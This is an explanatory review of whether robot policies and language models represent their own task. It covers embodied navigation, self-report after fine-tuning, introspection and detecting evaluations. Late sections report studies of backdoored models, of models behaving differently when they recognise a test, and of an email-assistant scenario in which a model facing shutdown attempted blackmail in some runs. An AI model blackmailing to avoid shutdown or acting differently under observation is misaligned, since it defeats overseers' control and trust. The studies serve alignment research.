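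The team also applied the design to driving. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a proposed four-second path out of 100, it got 92.1 with scene prediction and 89.5 without it. But they trained the driving system separately and without the web video, so the robot's and the car's predictors share a design but not weights, as was the case with ALVINN and the walking robot. Tian and colleagues also say their scene codes still depend on the camera's viewpoint, which rules out moving the system to a new body without further training.

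### Telling a policy how big it is

A policy that controls many bodies may do better with a description of the one it is controlling. *EA-Nav* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the body with four numbers: its length, width and height, and the height of the tallest obstacle it can get over. These matter because the same view can call for different actions, as when a cat can go through a narrow gap that a car has to avoid.

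Zhang and colleagues trained their policy on about 1,000 hours of first-person web video from eight categories of people, animals and vehicles, first with the four numbers and then without them. The numbers improved the policy's predictions and success rate, but removing them did not cause a dramatic drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the images already reveal a good deal about the body. The change from one frame to the next indicates speed, and the height of the viewpoint is related to size. GNM relies on the same kind of evidence.

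In a comparison of 1,000 clips from each category, however, videos from people and from wheelchairs could look alike to a standard vision model even though their patterns of movement differed. A policy that couldn't distinguish the two would probably learn an average of their behaviour.

A later experiment kept the images the same and changed only the stated body size. By then the policy had trained on robot recordings and could estimate how close a given path would come to an obstacle. Its estimate for the same path changed with the stated size, so it was using that information. It detected 84.9 per cent of risky paths for a body with a radius of 0.5 metres and 73.8 per cent for a radius of 2.5 metres, which was outside the training range.

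These results depended on extra training with artificially generated paths, some of which would make a body of the given size collide. Without this training, the detection rates were only 12.9 and 29.2 per cent, even though the policy still received the four numbers describing its body. The policy also needed examples in which its size determined whether it got through or hit something, just as robots learn to use an instruction when the same scene can call for different actions.

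The team tested a real quadruped and a small real wheeled robot, each at its original size and two enlarged sizes. At the largest size, their policy succeeded in three of five trials with the quadruped and two of five with the wheeled robot, while all four rival methods failed every time. Because there were so few trials and the policy also had special parts for detecting and correcting risky paths, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the advantage came from giving the policy the body's size.

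### Whether sharing hides the task or helps to represent it

If part of a network does the same thing in walking and driving, it seems that this part can't help identify which task the network is performing. If its activity is the same in both, its mutual information with the task is zero. Only the parts that differ can distinguish the tasks, so the more walking and driving share, the less of the network can be used to tell them apart.

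There is also an argument for the opposite conclusion. Two things can only differ in a respect that applies to both. Driving and walking are alternatives because both are ways of travelling. A machine with a separate, unconnected network for each activity has nothing inside it that makes them alternatives. If the networks shared a part that represented travelling along a path, the machine could represent driving as travelling on wheels and walking as travelling on legs. Evans would count these as thoughts with parts that can be recombined.

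Shared weights can still produce activations that reveal the task, so the argument that sharing hides it confuses weights with activations. All the robots that use GNM share its weights, but its activations can differ between a fast robot and a slow one. Activations can reveal the task even when they mean the same thing in both activities. For example, a machine that walks and drives equally often might have a unit that is on whenever an obstacle is near. If obstacles are near 80 per cent of the time in walking and 20 per cent in driving, the unit carries 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits about the activity. The unit represents the obstacle, and the information about the activity is a by-product. The mutual information is zero only if the shared part's activations have the same distribution in walking and driving.

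The argument that sharing helps is also incomplete, because two activities can use the same part of a network without that part representing what they have in common. For example, walking and driving could both depend on a unit that detects nearby obstacles, but that unit would not represent travelling or anything else about the activities themselves.

As Tian and colleagues trained it, DR-VLA can't help us decide between these arguments, because no single predictor serves both the robot and the car. The design does allow one predictor to be trained with a separate action generator for each body. But even that shared predictor's activity would probably reveal which body it was in, because the cameras differ and the scene approaches at different speeds. In half a second, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about seven metres, while a robot at walking pace travels less than one. A predictor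 that didn't distinguish these cases would forecast poorly, unless something else in its training corrected for speed.

The evidence for common content is stronger. Learning from videos of people improved the robot's score, so something in the predictor applied to both kinds of body. But the scene codes describe pedestrians, vehicles and relative distances, which are features of the world. Such information can be very useful to an agent without representing what the agent is doing, as with the theorems about world models. The training doesn't require the predictor to represent travelling as such.

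In the imagined version, the engineer's choice of action generator would mark the difference between walking and driving. The predictor would have no direct access to that choice, because DR-VLA passes information from the predictor to the action generator but not back. If someone connected the car's generator to the robot by mistake, the predictor would keep making forecasts. These might be badly wrong once the robot moved unexpectedly, but the standard system couldn't detect the errors, because it doesn't run the encoder that would produce the actual scene codes for comparison.

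One variant does run the encoder while the robot is operating, to give the action generator more information. It scores 0.897 instead of 0.884, but each decision takes 220 milliseconds instead of 120. An engineer could probably extend this variant to compare its forecasts with later codes. The robot could then detect when its own movement departed from an expectation common to several kinds of travel, which would be a more useful starting point for task awareness than two separate networks and a switch.

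### Knowing one's body and knowing one's task

When one policy controls many kinds of body, it is harder to tell whether the network knows that it is driving, because "driving" often describes the body. A car, for example, drives because it has wheels. It helps to distinguish the body, which affects what an action does, from the task, which sets the desired results. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, every robot has its own joints and dynamics, but the task is always to move at the commanded velocity. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, similarly list changes of task, environment and body as separate reasons why a robot's skill may fail, though they note that these changes can occur together.

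If a task is a mapping from situations to good actions, whether two robots have the same task can depend on what counts as part of the situation. If the situation includes only the camera image, a wide robot and a narrow one have different tasks, because the same image of a gap calls for different actions. They have the same task if the situation also includes the robot's body. Including the body is more natural here, because both robots are trying to reach the same place without hitting anything. But this is a decision about how to describe the robots, and examining the network won't settle it.

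With the line drawn this way, systems can distinguish between bodies without distinguishing between tasks, or the reverse.

| System | Bodies in training | Tasks | What indicates the body | What indicates the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual rat of Merel and colleagues | one | four | nothing, since it never varies | the surroundings |
| Walking policy | hundreds | moving at a commanded velocity | a description of each joint | nothing, since it never varies |
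| Policy of Zhang and colleagues | eight categories at first | reaching a target location | four measurements and the images | nothing, since it never varies |
| CrossFormer | 20 kinds | many | the chosen output part and the observations | a goal image or an instruction |

The walking policy adjusts to hundreds of bodies, but its training never required it to distinguish walking from anything else. On the contrast view, it might know that it has six legs rather than four without knowing that it is walking.

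An agent can sometimes work out what it is doing from what it knows about its body. For example, an agent that knows it has legs and no wheels could infer that it isn't driving. The delivery robot in DR-VLA has both legs and wheels, so it couldn't tell from its body alone whether it was stepping or rolling.

The policy doesn't need that information either. It outputs a series of positions and headings for the next second, and a lower-level controller presumably converts these into leg or wheel movements. GNM and ALVINN also leave the movement itself to other components. When one network of this kind serves a walking robot and a car, it navigates over a short distance for both. CrossFormer and the policy for simulated robots instead produce commands for the joints, so the network has to control the walking itself, and a command that suits a leg would be useless for a wheel.

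## Whether a model trained on a narrow task can say what it was trained to do

Researchers can train a language model on a narrow task and then ask it what the task was. They can't do this with a driving network whose only output is a steering command. On the self-representation view, a correct answer would be some evidence of task awareness, as long as it is more than a label attached during training.

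Jan Betley and colleagues tested this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) by fine-tuning models, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In one experiment, every example was a choice between a risky option and a safe one, such as a 50% chance of a large reward or a smaller sum for certain. The model learned to always take the risk, but nothing in the examples described the choices as risky. When the researchers asked the model about itself, it said it was inclined to take risks.

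Models that had learned to take the safe option described themselves as cautious. They couldn't have been repeating a description from the training examples, because there wasn't one, or looking back at their own choices, because none were in the conversation.

The results were weaker for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The models could sometimes tell that they had a backdoor, but by default they couldn't say what the trigger was.

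### Reporting a hundred sets of preferences

Risk-taking is a single familiar trait, and a model could end up with the right word for it in many ways. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made guessing much harder. They invented 100 characters, each shopping for one kind of thing, and gave each character random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. A character picks the option with the higher

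score = Σ (weight × attribute value)

Suppose Macbeth is choosing between two flats that differ only in ceiling height and floor area, and he gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −50. The first flat has values of 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.8 for floor area, so it scores 72 − 40 = 32. The second has values of 0.5 and 0.1, so it scores 40 − 5 = 35, and Macbeth chooses it.

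Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them any weights. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they would weigh each attribute when choosing as that character. The reported weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights implied by the models' choices. Before fine-tuning, the same models' reports correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what buyers like doesn't explain the result. Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

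In this experiment the character's name is a task signal, and the models' reports change with it, which is better evidence than a fixed answer would be. But a model that describes Macbeth's preferences in flats may only be describing a character, even though it makes the choices itself. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models examine their own internal processes, since training a model to have a preference might also train it to describe that preference correctly.

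### A single vector behind the choice and the report

Fine-tuning often leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new ones, called an adapter. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined what adapters add to the activations of Google's Gemma 3 12B model. For risky and safe choices, the addition lay along nearly the same line whatever the model was reading, including a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The adapter's effect was therefore roughly

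new activations = old activations + v

where v is a fixed vector. For a model that had learned to make safe choices, the words most closely aligned with v included "lowering" and "cautious". The team then trained a single vector directly, with no adapter. With this vector added, the model described its attitude to risk at least as accurately as the fine-tuned model did.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended this to two more of Betley's tasks, writing insecure code and playing a game in which the model has to get someone to say a secret word without saying it first or revealing the aim. The table shows how often the models' answers about themselves matched their training.

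| Trained behaviour | Adapters in every layer | Smallest possible adapter, in one layer | One vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Game with the word "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Game with the word "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The vectors in the last column were trained on examples of the behaviour, not of self-description. But some of the questions required little self-knowledge. One question was how the model felt after being told that the user had said "Ring". A pleased answer could just mean that training had made the word attractive.

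These results have two competing explanations. The model may have learned that it takes risks. Or v may make everything related to risk more prominent, so that the model picks the risky option when it has to choose and the word "risk" when it has to describe itself. The report would then be true and have the same cause as the behaviour, but the model needn't represent risk-taking as something it does. One useful test would be to ask the model what other people prefer. If v affects every answer, the model should describe them as risk-takers too.

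When Bozoukov and colleagues added the vectors for risky choices to the model and asked about its code, only 18 to 22 per cent of the answers described the code as insecure, so the shift isn't a general readiness to admit to bad behaviour. The vectors for the two behaviours were also nearly at right angles to each other. This suggests that fine-tuning doesn't create one general ability in the model to describe itself, though the original model could already have had one and applied it to both behaviours.

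One constant vector can't explain Plunkett's results, because the same model reported different weights for different characters. A shift could still explain them. In another task, Wang and colleagues taught the model about mathematical functions with made-up names, and adding a vector only where the name appeared was enough. Each of Plunkett's characters might have a similar vector.

Backdoors show more clearly that a network can respond correctly to a distinction between two tasks without being able to report it. Wang and colleagues trained models to take risks when a trigger was present and to choose safe options otherwise. The models did this almost perfectly on new examples, so they had task discrimination. But when asked about the backdoor, they did worse than the original model. *Tell me about yourself* had reported better results, so the failure may partly reflect the choice of model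 or training method.

A single vector may not be enough for every kind of self-report. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes models whose explanations came to match their changed behaviour better than their original behaviour. Among the adapters tested, only sufficiently large ones had this effect, although the smaller ones also changed behaviour.

### When reports and behaviour come apart

If a model's choices and self-descriptions share a source, an internal change that shifts one should also shift the other. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this in four small open models. They measured behaviour with two games in which a player can keep going for a larger reward but risks a loss. They collected self-reports with questionnaires about personality and willingness to take risks. They added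 various vectors to the models' activations and compared the effects with those of random vectors.

Vectors derived from personality descriptions changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but never clearly changed behaviour in the games. Vectors derived from the model's own choices had a median effect on behaviour of 42 times the standard deviation for random vectors, compared with 1.8 times for self-reports. Combining a vector of each kind could make a model describe itself as cautious while it took more risks, or the reverse.

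This conflicts with the single-vector results only if every vector that produces risky behaviour must represent risk in general. The vectors from the models' choices kept just 7 per cent of their effect when the team moved them from one game to the other, so they probably represented something specific, such as how many cards to turn over. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on examples of varied choices, and a general concept of risk was perhaps the easiest thing for training to use. A model's ability to name its task may therefore depend on whether training used a concept the model already had words for.

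### What an outsider can read from the activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a different way to discover what a model had been trained on. They gave 10,000 ordinary web texts to a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

difference = average (activations after − activations before)

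Although the texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, converting the difference into words often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". Adding a larger multiple of the difference made the model bring up that subject in unrelated conversations.

Another AI system used information from the activations of 33 fine-tuned models to work out what each had been fine-tuned for. It identified the broad purpose in 91 per cent of them. A version that could only chat with the models managed 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. Self-report revealed much less than the activations did, although models that had learned a word-guessing game openly said so.

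Someone who has both versions of a model can calculate this difference, but the fine-tuned model has only its own activations. Similarly, someone can identify the driving network's task from its weights only by comparing them with those of other networks. The shift also occurs with every kind of text, so the model can't use it to determine whether it is currently doing the task it was fine-tuned for.

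Adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data made the trace much weaker. When half the data was ordinary text, the AI system could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. This makes sense because a constant shift towards baking helps when every example is about baking but hurts when half of them aren't. The original training objective gives the contrast view a little support, since variety discourages a model from treating everything as its one task. But the researchers didn't test whether the varied training produced a task representation instead of the constant shift.

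### Detecting one's own internal states

A correct report isn't necessarily a report about oneself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a model to count as introspecting:

- its description of its internal state is accurate
- the description would change if the state changed
- the model doesn't infer the state from its own earlier output
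- the model represents the fact that it is in that state, and doesn't merely turn the state into words.

The last condition separates the two explanations of the risk reports. If someone makes a model more likely to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" without having recognised anything about itself. A model with a strong tendency to say "risk" might likewise answer "risk" when asked about its character.

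Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, therefore asked a question whose answer the state couldn't directly produce. He recorded the activations for a word such as "dust". He then told the model that he might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added the recorded activations while the model read and answered the question. Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect an injected thought. The injections also didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions, so they hadn't simply made it more agreeable.

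Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model knows what it is doing. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if it were the model's answer, and then asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. But when he also added the activations for "bread" at an earlier point, the model accepted the word as intended. The model evidently used its earlier internal state as well as the text to judge whether it had meant to say something. This is a little like Anscombe's distinction between knowing an action as its agent and knowing it as an onlooker, though a false memory of an intention worked as well as a real one.

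Anthropic later studied more directly which states a model can put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction in the activations for each word in the vocabulary. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to produce the word now or later. With these directions, they could list the words a model was disposed to say at any moment, even if it never said them.

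While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, its list included words for counting, as well as "halfway" and "done". The model seems to have represented the task and its progress in a form it could report. A second experiment shows that using information is different from being able to report it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the same passage with two questions. When it had to predict the next word, it correctly chose an adjective, but the word "adjective" wasn't on the list. When it had to say which part of speech came next, "adjective" appeared on the list while it was reading the passage.

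The model used the grammatical distinction both times, but it put the distinction into a form it could report only when asked the second question. The same could be true of tasks. A model that correctly says what it was trained to do might form that description only because someone asked, so the answer wouldn't show that it represents the task while performing it.

In two models trained to misbehave, however, relevant words appeared without such a question. One model had learned to write malicious code, and its list included "secretly" and "trick". These words describe a way of acting and not only a subject, so they are better evidence of task awareness than "culinary". They could still come from a constant shift like the one Minder and colleagues found.

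Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when no one interrupted it, and removing the directions for words like "honest" largely undid the improvement. Here the same representations affected both what the model would say and what it did, unlike the separate vectors in Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments.

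### Recognising a test

Language models sometimes have to tell a test from real use, although the same request could come up in both. Tests and real use count as different tasks only if they call for different actions. Developers usually want a model to behave the same way in both, so a model that behaves better in tests is making a distinction its developers didn't intend.

In September 2025, the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model recognised it was being tested had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent over an experimental training run. The rate depends greatly on the model and the situation. In the experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model said in 71 per cent of runs that the situation was a test, and it never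 attempted blackmail.

The researchers then removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "experiment" from the activations. The model now called the situation a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognising the test therefore affected both its reports and its behaviour, as one would expect from task awareness. The model still refused on ethical grounds in most of the other runs, so recognising the test wasn't the main reason for its restraint. The removed words also cover fiction in general, so removing their directions may have changed how seriously the model took the story as well as whether it thought someone was testing it.

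Other experiments have added recognition of evaluations instead of removing it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), moving activations towards those typical of evaluations made models say more often that they were being tested, though the size of the effect varied between models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a particular marker more often when a prompt suggests an evaluation. Telling the model that it wasn't in an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, probably because a deployed model can also be under evaluation.

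### Alternatives learned before the narrow training

Unlike the driving network, these models were not trained on only one task. Before fine-tuning, they had learned from text about many activities, including gambling, saving, writing secure code and driving. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents the relevant concept, and that fine-tuning only picks out and strengthens that representation. If so, a model that calls itself a risk-taker represented caution before fine-tuning. Its accurate description of itself is compatible with the contrast view, and doesn't show that narrow training alone can produce knowledge of a task.

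Plunkett's random preference weights remove part of this problem, because the models could not have learned from earlier text how much Macbeth disliked large flats. But the models had already learned what flats and preferences were, and that buyers could want other things.

Removing the problem completely would mean training models from random weights. Filtering every mention of risk out of the original text wouldn't be enough, because the model would then have no words for what it had learned. Teaching it the words "risky" and "safe" afterwards would supply the missing alternative.

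A better experiment could use a small simulated world with a simple language. One group of models would learn only to drive and to answer questions about the drive, such as whether the road surface was different from before. A second group would also learn to walk and find routes. Both groups would learn the word "different" in the same way, and the first would get extra driving so both had the same amount of training. All the models would need a memory of their recent commands, and none would experience a steering failure in training.

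The researchers would then show each model a recording of an ordinary drive, so that its steering commands had no effect, and ask whether anything was different. The models couldn't answer from the images alone. If the driving-only models detected the difference and also stopped planning where to park, they would have shown a basic form of task awareness without having encountered another task. If only the second group detected it, that would be good evidence that learning other tasks helps. If neither group did, the experiment would provide little evidence about the contrast view, because the models might be too weak to compare their commands with what followed.
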